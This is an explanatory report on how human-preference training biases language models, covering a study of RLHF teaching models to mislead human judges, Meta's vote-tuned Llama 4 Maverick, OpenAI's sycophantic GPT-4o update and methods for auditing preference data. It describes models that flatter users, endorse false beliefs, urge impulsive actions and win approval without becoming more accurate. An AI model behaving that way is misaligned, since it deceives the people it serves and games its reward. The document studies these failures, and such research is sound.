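An earlier, much-cited experiment seemed to show that training on approval can teach a model to persuade people of wrong answers, even if nobody deliberately adds a bias. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, first released in 2024, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained models on reading-comprehension questions and programming tasks. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. Training made the models better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. According to one published summary, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for reading comprehension and 18.3% for programming.

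*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* also tested replacing the learned reward with a perfect one, which rewarded only correct answers. The models gave more correct answers, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the training did not improve the explanations, so people often found them unconvincing and chose "unsure". If this is right, removing every bias from the reward could make a model lose votes, because some of its correct answers would no longer be persuasive.

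In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll review the original paper's code and argue that major bugs may explain a significant part of its results. They say the bugs made the training setup unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and that idea remains reasonable, but the original figures are poor evidence for the size of the effect.

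### From small models to current ones

Lamparth and colleagues' theorem is a reason not to generalise from their training experiment. If the outcome depends on how features occur together in the starting model's answers, results from one 3-billion-parameter model can show that substitution happens but not how often it happens elsewhere. The experiment also used one set of training prompts and one reward model, and a single AI judge graded all the TriviaQA answers.

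Larger models could be either less or more vulnerable. A model that answers most questions correctly needs fewer hedges, so a length penalty would remove fewer useful ones. But a more capable model may also be better at finding other ways to raise its reward. Zhang and colleagues say they lacked the resources to run their repeated training on models of around 70 billion parameters, so their results don't settle the question either.

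The warmth result has the broadest support because it appeared in five models of very different sizes, one of them commercial. But all five date from 2024, and the researchers trained them to imitate a few thousand replies. Companies use more elaborate training and may test for these errors. Ibrahim and colleagues add that messages combining sadness, a false belief and a factual question may be rare in practice. They also cite OpenAI's withdrawal of a sycophantic GPT-4o update as a sign that deployed models have similar problems.

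A more general test of bias substitution would apply the same mild length correction to several starting models and reward models, and stop when answers returned to their original length. Researchers would then count hedges, compliments, refusals and factual errors in the trained models' answers. If accuracy fell only when answers became much shorter than at the start, developers could avoid most of the harm by using weaker penalties.

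## Two released models that were tuned to please: Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o

The training experiments used small or older models that the public never used, but two cases arose outside the laboratory in April 2025. Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to win votes on Chatbot Arena, and OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that was unintentionally so flattering that the company withdrew it within days.

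### Which Maverick was on the leaderboard

Meta released Maverick as a downloadable model on 5 April 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), praised the model's value for money and cited a Chatbot Arena score of 1,417, but that score belonged to "an experimental chat version" that differed from the released model. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that the tested model was described as a version Meta had optimised for conversation, and that Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised entries.

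Arena responded on 8 April that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced on Willison's blog, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to update its policies.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was franker in an interview with Patel the same month (*Mark Zuckerberg*). He said his team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released model had no such tuning. He had a reason to say this, because it excuses the released model's low rank, but his account agrees with Arena's.

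Both companies' statements therefore document that the versions differed and that Meta had tuned one of them to win votes, but not how Meta did it. Meta described the released model's training in some detail but not the experimental version's, so we can only guess whether it trained the experimental version with a reward model built from Arena votes or used some other method.

### The manner of the experimental version

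The published battles show long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) noted. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) made a more systematic comparison by giving the released model the prompts from those battles. For each pair of answers and each trait, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the answer that showed more of the trait, or chose both or neither.

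Their measure, called strength, multiplies Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) by the share of pairs in which the annotator picked one answer. They set chance agreement at 50%, so for two versions of one model the product simplifies to

$$\text{strength} = \frac{n_{\text{arena}} - n_{\text{released}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

where $n_{\text{arena}}$ counts the pairs in which the Arena version showed more of the trait and $n_{\text{released}}$ those in which the released version did. A strength of 0.95 means that the Arena version showed more of the trait in at least 95% of pairs.

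| Trait | Strength for the Arena version | Does the usual style control measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 | Yes |
| More bold and italics | 0.96 | Bold only |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 | No |
| Engages more actively with the user | 0.95 | No |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 | No |
| Acknowledges limitations or uncertainty more | −0.03 | No |
| More avoidant tone | −0.07 | No |
| Follows the requested output format more strictly | −0.14 | No |
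| More formal language | −0.37 | No |

These figures measure how often the versions differed, not by how much, and they depend on an AI annotator's labels. Still, the Arena version was more enthusiastic and engaged more with the user on nearly every prompt. Its readiness to admit uncertainty hardly changed, and it followed formatting instructions slightly less well.

Findeis and colleagues applied the same measure to 10,000 Arena conversations from the summer of 2024, comparing the traits with the voters' choices. The strongest links were with structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16), followed by factual correctness (0.11), examples (0.10) and confident statements (0.10). Acknowledging uncertainty scored −0.05. These associations are not adjusted for which model wrote the answer. If they reflect real preferences, the preferences are mild, and Meta's tuning moved the model's length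 and formatting in the favoured direction in almost every answer.

### What remained after style control

The Decoder recorded the experimental version in second place on the ordinary leaderboard and in fifth place, with 1,307 points, when style control was on. On 12 April the released version stood 32nd. (Patel put it at 35th in his interview.)

Length and markdown therefore accounted for three places, and the corrected rank was still far above the released version's. The comparison is rough because no style-controlled rank is available for the released version, which placed 32nd without the correction. Its answers were shorter and plainer, so style control would probably have raised its rank and narrowed the gap. Scores in that part of the table were also close together, so a small difference in points could mean a difference of many places.

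The difference between 1,417 and 1,307 doesn't show that style accounted for 110 points, because the two scores come from separate regressions and adding the style covariates changes the scores of all the other models too. A sounder calculation would compare the gap between the two Mavericks without style control to the gap with it. If the two versions never appeared in the same table, their distances from a third model could be used instead. Arena has released the leaderboard history needed to attempt this.

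The remaining advantage could have come from the experimental version's enthusiasm, active engagement with the user or more personal wording. That version also fell in the tone analysis by Chen and colleagues, but their labels are too coarse to separate these traits. It may also have given more useful answers. Early technical problems may have hurt the released version too. When users reported uneven quality, Meta's head of generative AI blamed hosting services that had not yet set the model up properly.

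Luck in selection may also have helped. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private model variants that Meta tested on Arena before Llama 4's release. Arena did not require developers to publish the scores of all their variants. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, by chance alone. If the variants differ in manner, choosing the winner also selects the manner voters like best, even if nobody at the company knows what it is.

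No public record shows that Meta chose the experimental Maverick in this way. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. Singh and colleagues also found that training a model on more Arena data raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test drawn from the same kind of prompts. Tuning for Arena evidently raises win rates, but the gain may reflect better content, a more pleasing manner or both.

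### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. By Sunday 27 April the company knew something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributed this to an overemphasis on short-term feedback.

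OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) reports that GPT-4o validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, as well as flattering them.

In this second account, OpenAI says the update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

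As a made-up example of how this can happen, suppose the old mix of rewards gives sycophancy a weight of −1, so that training discourages it, and two changes each add 0.6.

| Training setup | Weight on sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Old mix | −1.0 |
| Old mix with either change alone | −0.4 |
| Old mix with both changes | +0.2 |

Sycophancy is still discouraged after either change alone, but the two changes together reward it. OpenAI normally tested many small adjustments separately and then evaluated the combined model. That final evaluation could have caught the reversal only if it had measured sycophancy.

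The company had three kinds of evidence before launch, apart from its safety tests:

- Its offline tests, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those for behaviour.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy.

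The release process had no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval than to testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call". The user trial measured pairwise votes as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. It was a poor check on the new reward because the update had added the same kind of thumbs feedback to training. If users press thumbs-up for agreeable answers in both training and the trial, the model will pass because of the sycophancy that the trial should detect.

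Only OpenAI itself has documented that it added the reward signal, launched despite the testers' doubts and had no test for sycophancy. The cause of the sycophancy is less certain. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that the changes "may have played a part". Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that signal mattered. It is also unclear why trial users approved of a model that OpenAI found unacceptable after two days of wider use. Flattery may please people at first and irritate them later, as the first account's remark about short-term feedback suggests.

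### Tests for sycophancy since then

In its second account, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over personality, reliability or deception problems even when user trials looked good, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases letting volunteers try a model before release. In its first account, it had promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback. Readers can check the system cards that OpenAI publishes with major models to see whether it followed through.

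Isley and colleagues found that several automatic sycophancy tests penalised replies that politely told users they were wrong. A company that used such a test to decide whether to release a model could make the model colder without making it more willing to disagree.

Outsiders can now track part of this behaviour. Findeis and colleagues gave 500 Arena prompts to successive Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models, up to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.3-Chat and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and compared each answer with GPT-4o's. The three families had converged on similar levels of complimenting the user but still differed clearly in their use of bold and italics. ChatGPT's manner changed more between versions than Claude's or Gemini's. The level of complimenting they converged on isn't necessarily a good one, and counting compliments doesn't reveal whether a model endorses a bad plan.

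### Goblins, and the problem of finding the cause

In a comparable but mostly comic case from 2026, OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 onwards mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in unrelated answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

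OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal used to train the Nerdy personality. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* explains that the signal scored answers with creature words higher than similar answers without them. The habit then spread beyond that personality, and OpenAI warned that later training can reinforce such habits, especially when developers reuse a model's outputs as training data.

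According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had that personality. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. As with GPT-4o, people discovered the oddity by using the model, but this time the company also found the feature that its reward favoured. It helped that a computer can count the word "goblin" and that OpenAI could compare otherwise similar answers with and without it.

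The two 2025 cases lack that kind of comparison. They show that a style people like can get a model to second place on a leaderboard, or past a company's checks and into a product with hundreds of millions of users. But OpenAI changed several parts of GPT-4o's training at once, and the experimental Maverick wrote longer, more enthusiastic and more engaging answers with more bold text in nearly every pair, so we can't tell from either case which change people liked. Researchers could still find out for Maverick, because its answers are public. They could tone down only the enthusiasm, or remove only the emoji, and ask new voters to compare each edited answer with the released model's.

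## Methods for finding features that nobody thought to measure

OpenAI's staff spotted the word "goblin" because it was so out of place, but a slightly overconfident tone is much harder to notice. Researchers can widen the search by labelling many features at once or by deriving features from the answers. They then have to check that the features they find are real.

### A questionnaire for every pair

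The simplest approach is to draw up a long list of features and have an AI judge compare each pair of answers on all of them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, did this with 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices between two answers:

1. Claude 2 suggested features, and the researchers merged similar ones into a list of about two dozen.
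2. GPT-4 answered one question per feature for each pair, such as which answer was "more authoritative and assertive", which was more empathetic, or which agreed better with the beliefs the user had stated. It could also say that the answers were alike. The labels $\phi_j$ were therefore $+1$, $-1$ or 0.
3. A logistic regression predicted the human choice from the labels:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_j \alpha_j \phi_j\Big)$$

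The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though an authoritative manner was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win.

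A questionnaire can only find features that its questions cover, and this one had no question about hedging, refusals or compliments to the user. The wording of the questions also affects what the labels measure. GPT-4 was told that authoritative answers "may not adequately express nuance", so that label combines a confident tone with a possible fault in the content. The regression also used GPT-4's judgment of which answer was more concise instead of a word count.

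Findeis and colleagues turned this approach into an open-source toolkit, which they used to compare the two Mavericks. The toolkit makes questionnaires easier to run on new datasets, but it still works best for traits that somebody can name.

### Deriving the list from the answers

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, avoid starting from a list. Their method has three steps:

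1. Convert both answers into embeddings and subtract one from the other. Then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that compresses this difference into 32 numbers and reconstructs it from them. On average only four of the 32 are non-zero for any pair, which encourages each number to stand for one recognisable kind of difference.
2. Show GPT-5 five pairs in which one of these numbers is large and ask what distinguishes the answers. A smaller model then uses the description to mark 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature if the marks correlate significantly with the number.
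3. Estimate how each remaining feature is related to people's choices, controlling for the difference in word count.

They applied this to seven datasets, after removing prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions. These are some of the features closest to confidence, hedging and refusals:

| Dataset | GPT-5's description, shortened | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
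|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 | 23% |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's circumstances | +1 (not significant) | 12% |

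A definite answer was an advantage on Reddit but a disadvantage in PRISM, where many conversations were about subjects such as abortion and religion. A single coefficient for confident tone would hide this difference.

The descriptions also combine different behaviours. The HH-RLHF feature covers both admitting doubt and dodging the question, so people may have been penalising the missing answer rather than the doubt. The regression also doesn't control for which model wrote each answer, and weaker models may dodge more often. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that the features may not cause people's choices, but point out that a model trained on those choices can still learn the features.

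On average, 19.6 of the 32 features had descriptions that passed the test in step 2, but the test is lenient. With 300 pairs and a correction for 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and at that level the description accounts for only 3% of the feature's variation. The average correlation was 0.33, which accounts for about 11% of the variation. The refusal feature was active in 16% of Arena pairs, but an AI judge found explicit refusals in only 8.8%, so the feature probably includes other kinds of unhelpful answer. The researchers call the descriptions a starting point and recommend reading examples.

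To compare datasets, an AI judge looked directly for the described traits in 10,000 pairs from each one. Using the autoencoder to find traits and the judge to measure them is a sensible combination.

The refusal feature shows how an unlisted feature can change a ranking. Movva and colleagues read examples in which it was strong and found that the refusals were mostly appropriate and the winning answer often contained unsafe content. They reversed the 1,000 votes with the highest values for this feature and recalculated the scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50. These shifts are surprisingly large for 1,000 votes out of two releases totalling about 240,000 conversations before filtering, so they need independent checking. Reversing a vote also has a larger effect than removing it, because it gives the refusal a win that no voter awarded.

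### Other automatic searches

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2024), an earlier method, also needs no list. A language model reads individual pairs and proposes principles that might explain the choices, then similar principles are grouped and tested with AI annotators. Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from each method on five datasets. Of their own 50 features, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 from *Inverse Constitutional AI*, which missed Arena voters' liking for markdown and dislike of refusals. However, in one regression with both sets of features on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, eight of the older method's features remained significant and only four of theirs did. The older method tends to find broad principles and the newer one specific habits, so it makes sense to use both.

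A developer can also search a reward model directly. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes training autoencoders on the inner layers of a 7-billion-parameter reward model to find the features that most raise or lower its reward. Christian and colleagues (2025), whose work Movva and colleagues discuss, looked for the words that reward models score highest in reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Neither search needs any votes, but one-word answers are a poor guide to ordinary ones. A feature that raises the reward is also a bias only if it does so for the wrong reasons, so someone still has to compare the reward with human choices or correct answers.

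### Balance tables

Before training a reward model, a developer can compare each feature's average in the chosen answers with its average in the rejected ones. A large difference shows that the data contain a shortcut the reward model could learn.

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, provide a useful example. They trained reward models to prefer harmful advice and needed a harmless preference for comparison. For this control they used 1,000 pairs in which both answers gave sound medical advice and the politer one was labelled as the winner. Their balance table revealed other differences:

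| | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 138.5 | 107.2 |
| Hedge words per answer | 6.05 | 4.43 |
| Hedge words per 100 tokens (calculated from the rows above) | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Answers with an exclamation mark | 41% | 0% |

The chosen answers had 37% more hedges, but only about 6% more per token, because most of the difference comes from their extra length. A balance table should therefore give rates as well as counts, but it still can't show differences in features that nobody measured. Puri and Prakash didn't notice that the politer answers also tended to be less specific until they read the pairs.

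The trained reward model was tested on 799 pairs, each with one harmful and one sound answer. The correlation between the gap in reward and the difference in hedges was 0.26, compared with 0.07 before training. The model preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of pairs, up from none before training. The harmful answers contained more hedges on average, so a learned preference for hedging might explain some of this increase.

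The higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean that each hedge now adds more reward, because training also reduced the standard deviation of the rewards from 13.3 to 2.3. Multiplying each correlation by the matching standard deviation gives a rough effect of 0.9 reward points per standard deviation of hedging before training and 0.6 afterwards. The penalty for harmful advice probably shrank most, which left hedging with more influence on which answer scores higher. The result is still a warning about unbalanced data, because the ranking of answers depends on relative influence. A regression that included length, politeness and harmfulness would show how much of the result is due to hedges.

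Preventing the imbalance is better when possible. Puri and Prakash set length and hedging in their harmful training data independently of which answer would win, and the hedge counts of the chosen and rejected answers differed by less than 3%.

### Is any style effect left over?

A residual test asks whether style still helps to predict votes once the regression includes the usual controls, even if nobody can say which feature is responsible:

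1. Fit a baseline regression with the models' identities, length and markdown.
2. Train a second predictor that sees only style. It might use punctuation, function words and tone labels, or read the answers with names, numbers and other content words blanked out.
3. Add its output to the baseline and see whether the predictions improve on votes from prompts and users that neither predictor has seen.

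If the predictions don't improve, the second predictor has found no further effect of style. Even an improvement may come from content, because function words reveal a good deal about a topic, and a text that often uses "if" and "because" may be better reasoned. The baseline has to include the models' identities, since otherwise the style predictor could improve the predictions just by recognising which model wrote each answer.

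The Compar:IA regression came close to this test. Length and the language measures raised its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, but a gain that small doesn't show that a feature is unimportant. Suppose an unmeasured feature matters as much as flattery did in the earlier invented example, with $d = 0.3$. If the log-odds are roughly normally distributed, adding that feature to a regression as accurate as this one would improve accuracy by only about one percentage point, even though a habitual difference of one standard deviation would be worth 52 rating points. A residual test therefore needs many votes to detect such a feature.

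Movva and colleagues compared their 32 features with a reward model they trained on the same choices, which shows roughly how much predictable signal the features miss. They measured AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen pair won by answer A above one won by answer B. On Arena, the features reached 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, so the features missed little of the signal that this reward model detected. On HH-RLHF, the figures were 0.587 and 0.789, so most of the predictable signal lay outside the 32 features. Both predictors had access to content, so the comparison can't show how much of the remaining signal is style.

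### Votes on questions with known answers

All the methods so far struggle to separate style from correctness. When questions have a recorded answer, researchers can grade both responses and separately analyse the pairs where both are right and the pairs where both are wrong. Within each group, a difference in the correctness of the final answer can't explain why the more confident response won.

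Sharma and colleagues ran a related test that set correctness against persuasion. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote messages in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They then compared a persuasive, sycophantic answer that agreed with the user against two truthful ones, a bare correction and a correction with an explanation. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Most of the 95% was therefore probably due to the missing explanation, which is a fair reason to score an answer lower.

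Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably on the harder misconceptions. They had no internet access and were judging replies to someone else's mistaken belief, so their errors show that a well-written falsehood can persuade a third party, not that people enjoy being agreed with. The sycophantic answers were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each one from 4,096 candidates.

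The recorded answers can be wrong too. Sharma and colleagues warn that some of their misconceptions may be true, and one of them, "microwaves work by directly heating the water inside food", is at least close to the truth. Two answers with the same conclusion can also differ in the quality of their reasoning. Pairs in which both answers are wrong come mostly from hard questions, where voters may react differently to hedging.

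### Bad labels, overlapping features and lucky finds

Random errors in labels pull a feature's estimated effect towards zero, as in the earlier example with a flattery classifier, while systematic errors can create an effect that isn't there. If an AI judge rates one answer better overall, it may also rate it more engaging, friendly and authoritative, much as crowd workers marked extra factual errors in answers that were merely off topic. These labels would then predict votes because they reflect its overall rating. One check is to have the judge compare an answer with a copy that differs only by a planted factual error, in which case it should report no difference in tone.

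Features that usually occur together are hard to separate. Sharma and colleagues asked one question about agreement with beliefs the user had stated and another about agreement with beliefs the user had implied. The two estimates were negatively correlated, so the data fitted almost equally well if one effect was larger and the other smaller. They therefore reported only the combined effect. The overall pattern held when they repeated the analysis without a sixth of the data and with individual features left out. Movva and colleagues estimate each feature separately, so one preference may appear under several features. To check one important case, they removed all pairs with explicit refusals, and Arena voters' preference for sexual content remained.

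A broad search will turn up some features by luck. If 32 features have no effect and the tests are independent, a 5% threshold will flag 1.6 of them on average, and the chance of at least one false alarm is about 81%. Across seven datasets, the expected number of false alarms rises to about 11. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0016 for one dataset. Analysts should count every question wording they tried as a test, not only the one they reported. The largest effect in a long list is also likely to be overestimated, because luck helped put it at the top, so analysts should re-estimate it on votes not used in the search.

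With enough votes, even an effect too small to matter passes any significance threshold, so its size in rating points is more informative than its p-value.

### A worked audit of hedging

Suppose that a search like this suggests that voters penalise hedging. All the numbers in this audit are invented.

| Step | Result | What would count against a bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Label 20,000 votes | The answers differ in hedging in 10,000 pairs | The answers hardly ever differ |
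| 2. Balance table | The more hedged answer won 45% of those 10,000 | It won about 50% |
| 3. Regression | Coefficient −0.12 (95% interval −0.16 to −0.08) | A narrow interval around zero |
| 4. Known answers | The more hedged answer wins 46%, whether both answers are right or both are wrong | It wins more than half when both are wrong |
| 5. Counterfactual pairs | The hedged version wins 46% of 2,000 votes (interval 44% to 48%) | It wins about 50% |
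| 6. Trained policy | The share of wrong answers with a hedge falls from 40% to 25% | The share stays near 40% |

The AI judge labels which answer in each pair expresses more doubt about its own claims, whether or not the doubt is justified. This criterion excludes phrases such as "you might enjoy this museum". People then check a sample of the pairs in which the judge picked an answer. They agree in 80% of cases, see no difference in 15% and pick the other answer in 5%. If these outcomes are scored 1, 0 and -1, the average human label is $0.80 - 0.05 = 0.75$ when the judge's is 1.

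**Balance table and regression.** The more hedged answer's 45% win rate corresponds to log-odds of −0.20. Controlling for model identity, length and markdown shrinks this to −0.12, so a good part of the raw penalty came from other factors, such as weaker models hedging more. Dividing by 0.75 to correct for label errors gives about −0.16, so the more hedged of two otherwise equal answers wins 46% of the time. If a model hedges more than its rival in 60% of pairs and less in 20%, it loses $0.4 \times 0.16 = 0.064$ in log-odds, or about 11 rating points.

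When the correct answers are known, hedging should count against a right answer and in favour of a wrong one, as in Fein and colleagues' test of reward models. Voters who penalise hedging equally in both cases are not responding to whether the doubt is justified. The effect can be measured in pairs with one right and one wrong answer. For example, if the right answer wins 68% of the time when the wrong one is hedged, but only 61% when the right one is hedged, its win rate is 7 percentage points lower in the second case.

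**Counterfactual pairs.** The auditors use RATE to make a hedged and a direct version of each finished answer. They check that both versions make the same claims and add only as many hedges as models normally use. New voters then compare the versions. Their 46% result matches the corrected regression. If the voters had split evenly, the regression would probably have picked up something that accompanies hedging, such as vaguer content.

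A bias in votes matters more if training passes it on to the policy. To test this, the auditors train one reward model on the original votes and another on data they adjusted so that hedging earns no reward or penalty. They use each reward model to train the same starting model, with several random seeds, and repeat everything with a starting model from another family.

| Share of the trained model's answers | Starting model | Original reward | Adjusted reward |
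|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers that contain a hedge | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Wrong answers that contain a hedge | 40% | 25% | 38% |
| Answers that are right | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Answers that compliment the user | 5% | 5% | 9% |

The original reward removed useful warnings along with needless ones, while accuracy stayed the same. If hedges had disappeared only from correct answers, training would have improved the model. The adjusted reward keeps most of the warnings, but compliments nearly double, which could be bias substitution. The auditors would now have to test flattery with the same six steps before recommending the adjusted reward.
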